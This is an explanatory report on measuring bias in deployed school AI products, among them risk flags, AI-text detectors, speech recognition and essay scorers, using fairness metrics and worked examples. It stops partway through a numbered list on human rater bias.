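# Testing AI Models in Schools for Bias After Release: Measuring Equal Performance Across Groups of Students

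## AI systems used on students, and what a bias test compares

A bias test of an AI product used in schools compares how well the product works for different groups of students. A group means students who share a characteristic that a school records, such as race, sex, disability, family income or first language. Many of these products are already deployed, meaning any trial has ended and schools now use them with students.

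AI is now common in American schools. Fifty-nine percent of educators in primary and secondary schools used AI tools last year, according to a Gallup poll reported in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026). *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report from the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), gives higher figures. It surveyed 806 middle and high school teachers and 1,030 high school students, and 85 percent of the teachers and 86 percent of the students said they had used AI during the 2024–25 school year, according to GovTech's summary. Part of the difference is probably that Gallup's figure includes teachers of younger children. Both surveys also count uses such as lesson planning, whereas a bias test concerns products that generate judgements about students or teach them directly.

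### Five kinds of product

Essay-scoring software reads a written answer and returns a number. Texas has used it since December 2023 on its state test, the STAAR. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine first scores every written answer in English, and humans then score at least 25 percent of them. Unusual and borderline answers also go to humans, and when a human scores an answer, that score counts. State officials say the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not learn from one answer to the next. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, counted 64,489 requests to rescore reading answers that spring, after which the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores. Computers had given 58 percent of those original scores and humans 42 percent. Both make errors,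 but these totals are not enough to tell whether the errors fall more heavily on one group of students.

A risk flag is a yes-or-no prediction about a student. A model estimates the chance that the student will drop out or fail a course, and the school looks at everyone above some threshold. CDT's *Responsible Use of Data and Technology in Education* (2021) listed dropout flags among the algorithmic tools that schools were adopting. Wisconsin has run a statewide version, the Dropout Early Warning System.

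Tutoring and feedback products respond in prose. Most new ones run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviews 70 empirical studies of these models in education and describes them explaining difficult material, commenting on drafts and grading, all work that teachers used to do. Rubin's *Survey* mentions recent bans on AI in New York City and Los Angeles schools.

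Speech transcription turns a recording of a student into text for captions, dictation, or checking how a child reads aloud. Its mistakes are wrong or missing words. If a second program grades the transcript, a student can lose marks for things they said correctly because the first program handles their accent badly.

AI-text detectors give a probability, or a verdict, that a machine wrote the work a student handed in. Some teachers use them to judge whether work is original (Fortune, 2026). The evidence on whether they treat students alike is mixed. In a policy memo, *Modernizing AI Analysis in Education Contexts*, Whitmer and Beiting (2024) compare two studies. Liang and colleagues found that several detectors often labelled the work of non-native English writers as AI-generated, although the students had written it before ChatGPT was available. Jiang and colleagues found no such bias when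 they tested a detector on essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. The two results are compatible because they concern different detectors and different writing, and a finding about one detector does not transfer to another.

### Who holds which data

Each of these outputs usually involves four parties. The model supplier trains a general AI model and sells access to it. The vendor builds the school product on top of that model and sells it, though sometimes the vendor has built the model too. The school district buys the product and decides what to do with its results. The student does the work that the product processes and is affected by the results.

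The information a bias test needs is spread across several parties. The supplier has the model but usually sees only the text or audio that the vendor's software sends it. The vendor has the inputs and outputs, so it knows which essay got which score. The district has the student records, which include race, disability, whether a student is an English learner (one whom the school has classified as still learning English), and eventually the exam results and graduations that show whether a prediction came true. Students and their families know things that may not be in any record, such as which language they speak at home.

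Schools were using algorithms built by other organisations before there were language models. *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a survey of the research by Baker and Hawn, described it as common for one organisation, perhaps a commercial one, to develop a predictive algorithm and for a school or district to apply it. With language models, another company is involved, and it can change the underlying model without ever having seen a student record.

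In a chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee reduce a bias test to two steps: get data on who the students are, then check the model's performance for each group. The second step is arithmetic, but the first is harder because the vendor has the model's outputs and the district has the data on students' groups. Whitmer and Beiting regard student records as largely closed to developers, for training or for testing, because of FERPA, the US student privacy law. Baker and colleagues also note that group data can be hard to collect later if nobody collected it at the start.

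### Right answers and errors

Testers check a system's output against a reference label, which is the answer they treat as correct. For an essay score, the label is normally a human rater's score. Texas trained its scoring engine on human scores and requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. For a dropout flag, the label is whether the student later dropped out, and for a transcript, it is a careful person's transcript of the same recording. Liang and colleagues had an unusually reliable label when they tested AI-writing detectors, because the essays were written before ChatGPT was released. An AI tutor's explanation has no obvious reference label.

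A bias test can mislead when the labels that testers treat as correct are themselves biased. Baker and Hawn give the example of a model that predicts violence in school. If staff write up Black students for behaviour that they overlook in others, the labels are wrong more often for Black students. Comparing the model's predictions with those labels then cannot show that it works equally well for both groups, even with more data of the same kind.

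Suppose, then, that the labels are sound, and that a product has looked at 200 students to decide who needs extra help.

| | Needs help | Does not need help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 135 | 145 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The 15 students whom the product flagged but who did not need help are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of all students who did not need help, which is 15 of 150, or 10 percent. The 10 students who needed help but got no flag are false negatives. The false negative rate is their share of all students who needed help, which is 10 of 50, or 20 percent. Researchers often report recall instead, which is the share of students needing help whom the product flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged students who needed help, here 40 of 55, or about 73 percent.

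Confusion about these rates usually comes from their different denominators. A parent whose child was flagged needs the precision, while one whose child is struggling needs the false negative rate. Accuracy, the share of all 200 students the product classified correctly, is 87.5 percent, but it doesn't help either parent much. A product that never flagged anyone would reach 75 percent.

To check for bias, testers fill in this table for each group and compare the rates. Which rate matters most depends on the product. A false positive from a text detector means an honest student is accused of cheating, while one from a reading screener may mean a child gets a few unneeded lessons. Essay scores and transcripts do not fit into the table's four boxes, so testers compare the size of the errors instead, such as how far machine scores are above or below human scores in each group.

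### Three things called bias

People use "bias" to mean at least three different problems with these products, and a test for one can miss the others.

Bias can mean three things. The first is a gap in how well the model works. Baker and Hawn use this as their working definition, describing bias as performance that is substantially better or worse across mutually exclusive groups. The second, called allocative harm, is a gap in what happens to students afterwards, such as who gets tutoring, who gets a college place or who is accused of wrongdoing. The third, called representational harm, is output that demeans a group. Baker and Hawn cite an example from outside schools, in which Latanya Sweeney found that online advertisements containing the word "criminal" appeared more often after searches for first names associated with Black people. A tutoring chatbot could produce similarly demeaning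 content even if it answered every algebra problem correctly.

The performance gap is the main subject here. Education researchers have studied this gap more than others, and a vendor can measure it directly from its own outputs once it knows which group each student belongs to.

A gap in a model's performance becomes a gap in student outcomes when somebody acts on the output before anyone catches the error. The type of error then determines the harm. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts dropping out of high school. If its recall is 20 percent lower for a disadvantaged group, many students in that group who need help will not receive it. If its precision is 20 percent lower, many will receive interventions they do not need, which at best wastes their time. Whitmer and Beiting report that Wisconsin's system disproportionately flagged African American and Hispanic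 students as likely dropouts when most of them were not at risk. They worry that a teacher who sees the flag will treat the student differently and so make dropping out more likely.

If a teacher checks every flag and discards the wrong ones, though, a gap between groups in false positives may harm nobody. Students the product missed are harder to help, because the teacher has no flag to check.

Outcomes can also differ between groups when the model works equally well for everyone. This could plausibly happen in Texas, where district staff must request a rescore and there is a fee unless the score changes. Menchaca quotes the director of a school accountability centre, who attributed the rise in requests to superintendents hearing about the process from one another and from the media. An engine with identical error rates for all groups could therefore leave more wrong scores uncorrected in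 districts that had not heard about the process, and comparing error rates would not reveal this.

### From test fairness to algorithmic bias

The idea of checking a scoring instrument group by group came from educational testing about sixty years ago. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which people began to ask whether admissions and hiring tests discriminated in violation of the new law. T. Anne Cleary of the testing company ETS gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Cleary considered a test biased against a group if it predicted outcomes for its members that were consistently too low, and biased in their favour if the predictions were consistently too high. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the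 SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

Others soon objected that fairness depends on how a test is used, including where a college sets its cut-off, and they proposed rival criteria. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal recall across groups. Robert Linn described equal precision the same year but did not recommend it. By the late 1970s this work had largely stopped, with no agreed way to choose among the several definitions. Test makers kept a narrower tool, differential item functioning, which is used to find individual questions that are harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

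Computer scientists arrived at many similar definitions after 2011, several of them identical to the earlier ones, and Baker and Hawn brought the question back to schools. The studies they gathered had mixed results. Hu and Rangwala's models for predicting who would fail a course generally performed worse for African American students, but not consistently from course to course. Christie and colleagues found only very minor differences by race in a school dropout model. Most of the studies come from the United States and concern race, nationality or gender. The only one with results for indigenous students, by Anderson and colleagues, included 44 of them among more than 14,000 learners. A vendor cannot tell from these studies whether its own product performs worse for some groups, or which groups those would be.

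### A made-up reading product

A single invented example will carry the arithmetic from here on. A vendor sells a district a product that flags students who need help with reading. It runs on an underlying model from another company. Each autumn it works through students' classroom exercises, gives every student a probability of needing help, and flags those above a threshold. The reference label is whether the student falls below the district's pass mark on a reading test in the spring. (A real vendor would have to worry that successful help in the winter lifts a flagged student over the mark and makes a correct flag look like a false positive. The example ignores this.)

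The district has 10,000 students in two groups.

| | Students | Share who need help | Need help | Do not need help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 20 percent | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Group B | 2,000 | 40 percent | 800 | 1,200 |

Before the product is used, the groups already differ in how many students need help: 20 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. Group B makes up a fifth of the students and a third of those who need help. If the product missed 10 percent of the students who need help in group A (160 students) and 25 percent in group B (200 students), the false negative rate for the whole district would be 15 percent. A district that saw only that figure would not know that the product was two and a half times as likely to miss a struggling reader in group B as one in group A.

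## Four meanings of equal performance, and why they conflict

Suppose the vendor of the made-up reading product closes the gap in missed readers. In each group, the product now flags 80 percent of the students who need help (the true positive rate, or recall) and 10 percent of those who do not.

| | Flagged, needs help | Flagged, does not need help | All flags | Share of group flagged | Precision |
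|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,280 of 1,600 | 640 of 6,400 | 1,920 | 24 percent | 66.7 percent |
| Group B | 640 of 800 | 120 of 1,200 | 760 | 38 percent | 84.2 percent |

The vendor can point out that the error rates are identical for both groups. A parent in group B can object that the product flags 38 percent of that group and only 24 percent of group A. A parent in group A can object that a third of the flags in that group are wrong, compared with about a sixth in group B. All three have the arithmetic right but disagree about what "equal" means. As long as the share of students who need help differs between the groups, no realistic product will satisfy all of them.

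The formulas below use P(X | Y) for the share of the students in Y for whom X is true.

### Equal flag rates

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

Researchers call this statistical parity or demographic parity. It needs no reference label, so a vendor can check it in the autumn without waiting for the spring reading test.

Equal flag rates are a poor target for the reading product. A product that never made a mistake would flag 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, so it would miss this target. If the vendor kept the same 2,680 flags but flagged both groups at the same rate, group B would get 536, and at least 264 of its 800 students who need help would not be flagged. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, raise the same objection about online courses. If women do drop out of data science courses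 more often, a model held to equal flag rates could not predict this, and the course could not direct help to them.

Equal flag rates make more sense when a school hands out something every group should share in. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives hiring and admissions as examples, since law or policy may call for equal proportions there.

### Equal error rates

P(flagged | does not need help, group A) = P(flagged | does not need help, group B)

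P(not flagged | needs help, group A) = P(not flagged | needs help, group B)

These are equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, and a product that meets both has what researchers call equalized odds. Both rates are compared among students whose actual situation is the same, so two children who read equally badly should have the same chance of getting help, whichever group they belong to.

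The equality holds only at one threshold. If a district lowers the threshold from 50 percent to 30 percent because it has hired more reading teachers, both error rates change, and they may change by different amounts in the two groups.

### Equal precision and calibration

P(needs help | flagged, group A) = P(needs help | flagged, group B)

Equal precision, also called predictive parity, starts from the flag and asks how often it is right. Calibration asks the same of every score the product gives out:

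P(needs help | score = s, group) = s, for every score s and in each group

If the product gives 100 students in group B a 30 percent chance of needing help, about 30 of them should turn out to need it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that otherwise, whoever reads the scores has a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. A teacher would have such a reason if a score of 30 percent meant a 20 percent chance in one group and a 40 percent chance in the other.

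Chouldechova points out that calibration does not guarantee equal precision, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in each group. Suppose every flagged student in group A has a score of 60 percent, while in group B half have 60 percent and half have 90 percent. If the scores are calibrated, precision is 60 percent in group A and 75 percent in group B.

Even a useless product can easily be calibrated. If 20 percent of students in group A and 40 percent in group B need help, a vendor could give every student their group's percentage as a score. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a school couldn't use them to tell which students within either group need help.

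### Equal ability to rank students

Equal performance can also mean that a product ranks students equally accurately for each group, whatever threshold the school picks. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is used to measure this.

In this example, groups A and B each have eight students, four of whom need help. The product gives the students in each group the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The students who need help score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in group A, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 in group B. The threshold starts high enough that the product flags only the top student in each group, and each time it is lowered, the product flags one more student per group.

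| Flag everyone at or above | A: true positive rate | A: false positive rate | B: true positive rate | B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 percent | 0 | 25 percent | 0 |
| 0.8 | 50 percent | 0 | 50 percent | 0 |
| 0.7 | 50 percent | 25 percent | 75 percent | 0 |
| 0.6 | 75 percent | 25 percent | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| 0.5 | 75 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 50 percent |
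| 0.4 | 100 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| 0.3 | 100 percent | 75 percent | 100 percent | 75 percent |
| 0.2 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

Each row gives one point per group. A group's ROC curve joins its points on a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. A good product's curve climbs steeply at the left because the product finds most of the students who need help before it starts flagging the others. Random guessing gives a diagonal line.

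The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes this in one number, which is the probability that a randomly chosen student who needs help gets a higher score than a randomly chosen student who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, each group has 16 possible pairs of a student who needs help and one who does not. The product orders 13 of them correctly in each group, so both AUCs are 0.81.

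By that measure the product performs exactly equally for both groups, but a school would notice a difference. To avoid all false positives, the school could find only two of the four struggling readers in group A, but three of the four in group B. To find all four in each group, it would have to flag half of the other students in group A and three quarters of them in group B. The two curves cross, so group B's advantage at strict thresholds cancels out group A's advantage at lenient ones.

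Gardner and colleagues devised ABROCA, the Absolute Between-ROC Area, to stop this cancelling. It is the area between the two curves, counted as positive whichever curve is on top:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ | ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t) | dt

Here t is the false positive rate, and ROC_A(t) is the product's true positive rate in group A at t. In the example, the curves are 25 percentage points apart over each of two quarters of the range of t, so ABROCA is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125, although the difference in AUC is zero.

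ABROCA doesn't show which group is worse off, and a model with a low ABROCA can still predict poorly. Gardner and colleagues tested five dropout models on the latest session of 44 online courses, with 1.1 million students in the test data, and compared men with women, inferring gender from first names. The model with the lowest average ABROCA, 0.018, also had the lowest average AUC, 0.558, which is only slightly better than guessing. The model with the best AUC, 0.715, had the second-lowest ABROCA, 0.028, which suggests that vendors need not give up accuracy to narrow the gap. A buyer who sees an ABROCA should also ask for each group's AUC and the number of students. The number of students matters because Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, found that small samples push ABROCA above zero by chance.

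### Why a product cannot have all four

A group's base rate, p, is the share of its students who need help. The base rate is 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

When base rates differ, equal error rates rule out equal flag rates, unless the product flags students who need help and students who do not at the same rate. A group's flag rate is p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates, the gap in their flag rates is the gap in their base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the reading product, that is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.14, which is the gap between 24 and 38 percent.

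The conflict with equal precision takes one more step. In a group of N students:

- True positives = p × N × (1 − false negative rate)
- False positives = (1 − p) × N × false positive rate

Precision is true positives divided by all flags, so (1 − precision) / precision equals false positives divided by true positives. Substituting the two expressions and rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

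False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, the last two terms are the same for both, but the first term differs unless the base rates are equal. The first term is 0.25 for group A and 0.67 for group B, so the false positive rate in group B must be 2.67 times as high as in group A.

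Suppose the district requires the reading product's precision in group B to match the 66.7 percent in group A, while the product still finds 80 percent of struggling readers. The false positive rate in group B then rises from 10 percent to 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 26.7 percent. The product would have to flag 320 children in group B who read well enough, up from 120, and the extra 200 flags would benefit nobody. The district could instead try to raise precision in group A to 84.2 percent. The product would then have to cut its false positive rate in group A to 3.75 percent without missing more struggling readers, which requires a better model, not just a different threshold.

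Chouldechova worked this out in response to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. The data supported both claims. In the 6,150 records Chouldechova analysed, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

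Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores, without any threshold. They set three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the property in question (here, needing help), and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. The reading product shows why these clash. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal its base rate. Let x be the average score of students who need help and y the average score of the others, the same in both groups. Then:

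- Group A: 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2
- Group B: 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the product would have to give every struggling reader a score of 100 percent and everyone else zero.

This shows the two exceptions in their theorem. All three conditions can hold if prediction is perfect or if the base rates are equal. They also proved that a product can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of these exceptions. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to teachers who rate students by hand.

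Chouldechova's identity also allows precision and false positive rates to be equal across groups if the product makes no false positives. Precision is then 100 percent and the false positive rate is zero in every group, even if the product misses some students. This hardly helps a reading screener, but it matters for AI-text detectors, because a vendor can choose to miss a lot of AI writing so that almost nobody is wrongly accused.

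The size of the conflict depends on the difference in base rates. If 22 percent of group B needed help instead of 40 percent, equal precision would require a false positive rate of 11.3 percent in group B, compared with 10 percent in group A, a difference many districts could accept.

Equal ranking does not remove the conflict either. Suppose the scores are calibrated and students' exercises are equally informative in both groups, so the ROC curves are identical. In group A, where the base rate is 20 percent, a student's work has to be four times as typical of struggling readers as of other students to bring the score to 50 percent. In group B, where the base rate is 40 percent, it only has to be one and a half times as typical. A single threshold of 50 percent therefore flags students in group B on weaker evidence, which gives that group higher rates of both true positives and false positives.

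Real student data show the same thing. Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained six models to predict who would pass the bar exam, using 20,798 American law school records, and compared the results for white and non-white students (*Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*). The results for two of the models follow.

| Gap between white and non-white students | AdaFair | Naive Bayes |
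|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to pass | 0 | 0.525 |
| True positive rate | 0 | 0.467 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0.344 |
| Precision | 0.189 | 0.013 |
| ABROCA | 0.082 | 0.032 |

AdaFair, a method designed to produce fair predictions, has no gap on the first three measures but the largest precision gap of the six models. Naive Bayes, a simple standard method, has the largest gaps in predicted passes and true positive rates, and the smallest in precision and ABROCA. AdaFair's zero gaps are less impressive given that its accuracy, averaged over passes and fails, is 50 percent, the same as a model that predicts everyone will pass.

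### Which measure fits which use

Since a vendor can't meet all four meanings of equal performance at once, it has to decide which inequality would do the most harm. That depends on what the school does with the output.

If a flag brings extra reading lessons, equalising the false negative rate should come first, because a missed student loses more than one who gets a few unneeded lessons. If the help is something families would rather avoid, such as removal from an ordinary class, the false positive rate deserves at least as much weight.

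If a flag brings an accusation, the false positive rate matters most, and equal precision is a bad goal. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 students, and 500 students in the first group and 100 in the second handed in AI-written work. A detector catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest students in both groups. Its precision is about 98 percent in the first group and 82 percent in the second. To equalise precision by lowering the first group's figure, the detector would have to flag 18 percent of that group's honest students, who would face more false accusations because more of their classmates used AI.

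If teachers see the probability itself, calibration matters most, because they will act on the number. If a school gives 50 tutoring places to the students with the 50 highest scores, the ranking matters. The ranking can put a group at a disadvantage even without any systematic skew in the scores. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports that groups for which prediction is harder, with a lower AUC, tend to get less extreme scores. Fewer of their members then reach the top of the list, although they may need help just as much.

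ABROCA is most useful to a vendor that sells to many districts and does not know what threshold each will choose. Once a district has fixed its threshold, the error rates at that threshold are more informative, because ABROCA includes differences at thresholds the district does not use. As a compromise, Gardner and colleagues allow for calculating the area only over the range of thresholds that schools might plausibly choose.

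A vendor that picks its measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its product passes, as the law school models show. A district should therefore ask the vendor to name its measure in advance and to publish the results on the others as well. All of these measures except the flag rate also depend on sound reference labels.

### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

AI-text detectors are a good test case for this reasoning because their false positives are easy to count in essays written before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022.

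*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5 percent of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

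The researchers attributed the difference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. AI text tends to have low perplexity, and so does the writing of people with a smaller English vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 12 percent. When they had it simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5 to 57 percent. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because an AI had in fact rewritten the American essays.

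The study is limited as a comparison of groups because the two sets of essays differ in the writers' ages, the task and the source as well as in first language. The samples were also small, and most of the detectors ran on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The newer studies are much larger and find gaps that vary greatly from one detector to another.

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. Twelve detectors gave English learners' essays a higher average score for being machine-written, though the difference was usually small. The largest difference was 0.18, from a detector that was no better than chance at telling AI text from human text (AUC 0.48). The most accurate detector, Desklib, had an AUC of 0.99 and a difference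 of 0.001. Across all 16, more accurate detectors tended to show less bias (a correlation of −0.49).

Stowe and colleagues also found that the problem mainly affected English learners who were not white. Seven detectors flagged this group's essays significantly more often than other essays, while only one did so for white English learners. Sample size may explain some of this contrast, since there were 9,443 essays by non-white English learners and 1,221 by white ones, and a smaller sample makes a gap harder to detect. Other results do not fit a simple pattern of disadvantage, as most detectors were more likely to flag Asian and Pacific Islander students and less likely to flag Black students.

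Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), who work at Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly, got a less reassuring result for Desklib in *BAID*. They report a recall of 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other students. If recall here means the share of human essays that the detector recognised as human, as their discussion implies, Desklib wrongly flagged 23 percent of English learners' essays and 15 percent of the others. Both studies drew on the same public collection of student essays, so the students probably don't explain why the results differ. The reason may be that Basu and colleagues used the detector's default threshold, while Stowe and colleagues set theirs where false positives and false negatives were equally common. A school might not use either threshold.

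Whether a text is flagged can depend more on the detector than on anything about the writer. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 AI detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT was released. One detector flagged almost none of them and another flagged all of them. Professional editing did not reliably help, since it cut one detector's false positive rate from 17 to 8 percent but raised another's from 25 to 32 percent. The study included no native speakers, so it can't measure a gap between groups, but it undermines general advice to non-native students to polish their prose to avoid being flagged.

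The strongest contrary evidence comes from a study of GPTZero, a commercial detector. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran it on 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, counting only essays it labelled AI-written with high confidence. In the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT much, it flagged almost nothing, and the researchers found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. By the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 69 percent of international applicants and 39 percent of domestic applicants.

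A tester comparing flag rates would call that a bias of 30 percentage points, while one comparing false positive rates would find no problem. The false positive rate is the better guide when a flag can lead to an accusation, and the most plausible explanation for the gap is that more international applicants used AI. But those applicants were adults whose English was good enough for graduate school, so the finding doesn't show that GPTZero is fair to a 12-year-old who arrived in the country last year.

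*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) makes a serious argument that the gap can never fully go away. It finds that detectors largely measure how typical a piece of writing is, so the trait that puts some writers at a disadvantage is the same one the detector uses to decide. It also presents an impossibility result in the style of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues. Even if that is right, the gap can be small in practice. If a detector's false positive rate is below 1 percent in every group, no two groups can differ by more than 1 percentage point. Keeping the rate that low makes a detector miss more AI writing, and few detectors remain useful under that limit. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an audit of four detectors by Jabarian and Imas in which only one commercial system could still detect AI text when the false positive rate had to stay below 0.5 percent.

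*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* also objects to the whole comparison. Formal, formulaic writing looks more like machine writing whoever produces it, so part of a measured gap may come from the conditions in which a group usually writes. Length is another such condition. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap for non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. A test on long essays therefore does not show how the detector treats short homework answers. Whether the cause was their first language or a five-paragraph template their teacher required makes no difference to a wrongly accused student, but the cause matters a lot to a vendor, because a minimum length is easy to enforce.

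### Speech recognition and children reading aloud

Speech recognition has a checkable answer too. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If a child says 100 words and the software gets four wrong, leaves one out and adds one, the word error rate is 6 percent. A tester can compare this rate across dialects or first languages. For captions or dictation, where every mistake is a similar nuisance, that comparison may be enough.

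It is not enough for a product that listens to children read and marks their mistakes. Suppose two children each read a 100-word passage and misread 10 words, and the software makes six errors in transcribing each child. With the first child, all six errors consist of writing down the printed word when the child said something else, so the product misses six of the 10 misreadings. With the second child, all six errors are on words the child read correctly, so the product catches all 10 misreadings but also marks six correct words as misread.

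The word error rate is 6 percent for both children. If the first child is typical of one group and the second of another, the first group seems to read better than it does and may miss out on help, while the second group loses marks for correct reading. To detect this, the tester has to measure, word by word, the false negative rate (the share of misreadings the product missed) and the false positive rate (the share of correctly read words it marked wrong).

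Dialect makes the second kind of error more likely. A child who reads "she walks" aloud as "she walk" may be following the grammar of the dialect spoken at home. Even if the speech recognition correctly transcribes "walk", a program that compares the transcript with the page will mark a mistake. So the school has to decide first whether such a reading counts as a misreading, and the tester has to use the same rule for the reference labels.

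Baker and colleagues, citing studies by Wang, Zechner and Sun and by Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, warn of a similar problem in automated tests of English proficiency, which may systematically underrate people from some countries and so keep them from getting a college place. The errors that matter most here are those that lower a score, and a vendor that reported only an average word error rate for each country would not reveal them.

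## When the right answer is a human judgement: automated essay scoring

Nothing settles whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4 the way a recording can settle what a child said, so vendors of essay-scoring software use human scores as the reference label. To test the software for bias, they have to measure how closely its scores match the human scores for each group of students, and also check whether the raters treated the groups alike. Good statistical tools exist for measuring the match, but checking the raters is much harder.

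### Measuring the match with human raters

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the human and machine scores for the same essay) / (average squared difference when every human score is paired with every machine score)

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the machine does no better than shuffling its scores among the essays would. QWK squares the difference between the machine's score and the human's, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. Squaring also removes the sign, so QWK does not show whether the machine scores too high or too low.

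The standardised mean difference, or SMD, does show the direction. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, calculate it for each group as:

SMD = (average machine score − average human score) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of the human and machine scores. A negative SMD means the machine scores the group lower, on average, than human raters do. Badola and colleagues trained a small language model on 10,875 student essays and found SMDs between 0.15 and 0.18 for every racial group. The model scored every group too high by about the same amount, so it hardly changed the gaps between groups. A tester looking for bias should compare the groups' SMDs with each other as well as with zero.

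Testers can also compare the gap between two groups' average scores from human raters with the same gap in the machine's scores. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the human gap as the baseline. If the machine gap is larger, the software has widened the difference between the groups.

A small example shows how a high QWK can hide a problem. A vendor tests its scorer on 100 essays, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, on a scale of 1 to 5. In each group, human raters gave 10 percent of the essays a 1, 20 percent a 2, 40 percent a 3, 20 percent a 4 and 10 percent a 5.

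| | Essays | Human average | Machine average | Same score | Machine 1 point higher | Machine 1 point lower | QWK | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 72 | 4 | 4 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Group B | 20 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.80 | −0.47 |
| All | 100 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 82 | 4 | 14 | 0.93 | −0.09 |

The machine was one point off on 18 essays, so the average squared difference is 0.18. Pairing every human score with every machine score gives an average of 2.5, so the QWK is 1 − 0.18 / 2.5 = 0.93. That is excellent, and slightly higher than the 0.91 that Huang and Wilson (2025) report for two trained human raters in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*. Yet the machine took a point off half of group B's essays, and its scores show a half-point gap between the groups where the human scores show none. Even group B's QWK of 0.80 would look respectable by itself.

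Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, recommend checking that accuracy is similar across groups and that the average signed error in each group is close to zero. When they tested their own scorer this way, they found signs of unequal treatment across essay topics. If one group writes mostly on one topic, a topic effect can look like a group effect.

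### Equal agreement with unfair raters

All of these measures take the human scores as correct. The difficulty with that can be set out in four steps:

1. A bias test of an essay scorer compares its scores with those of human raters.
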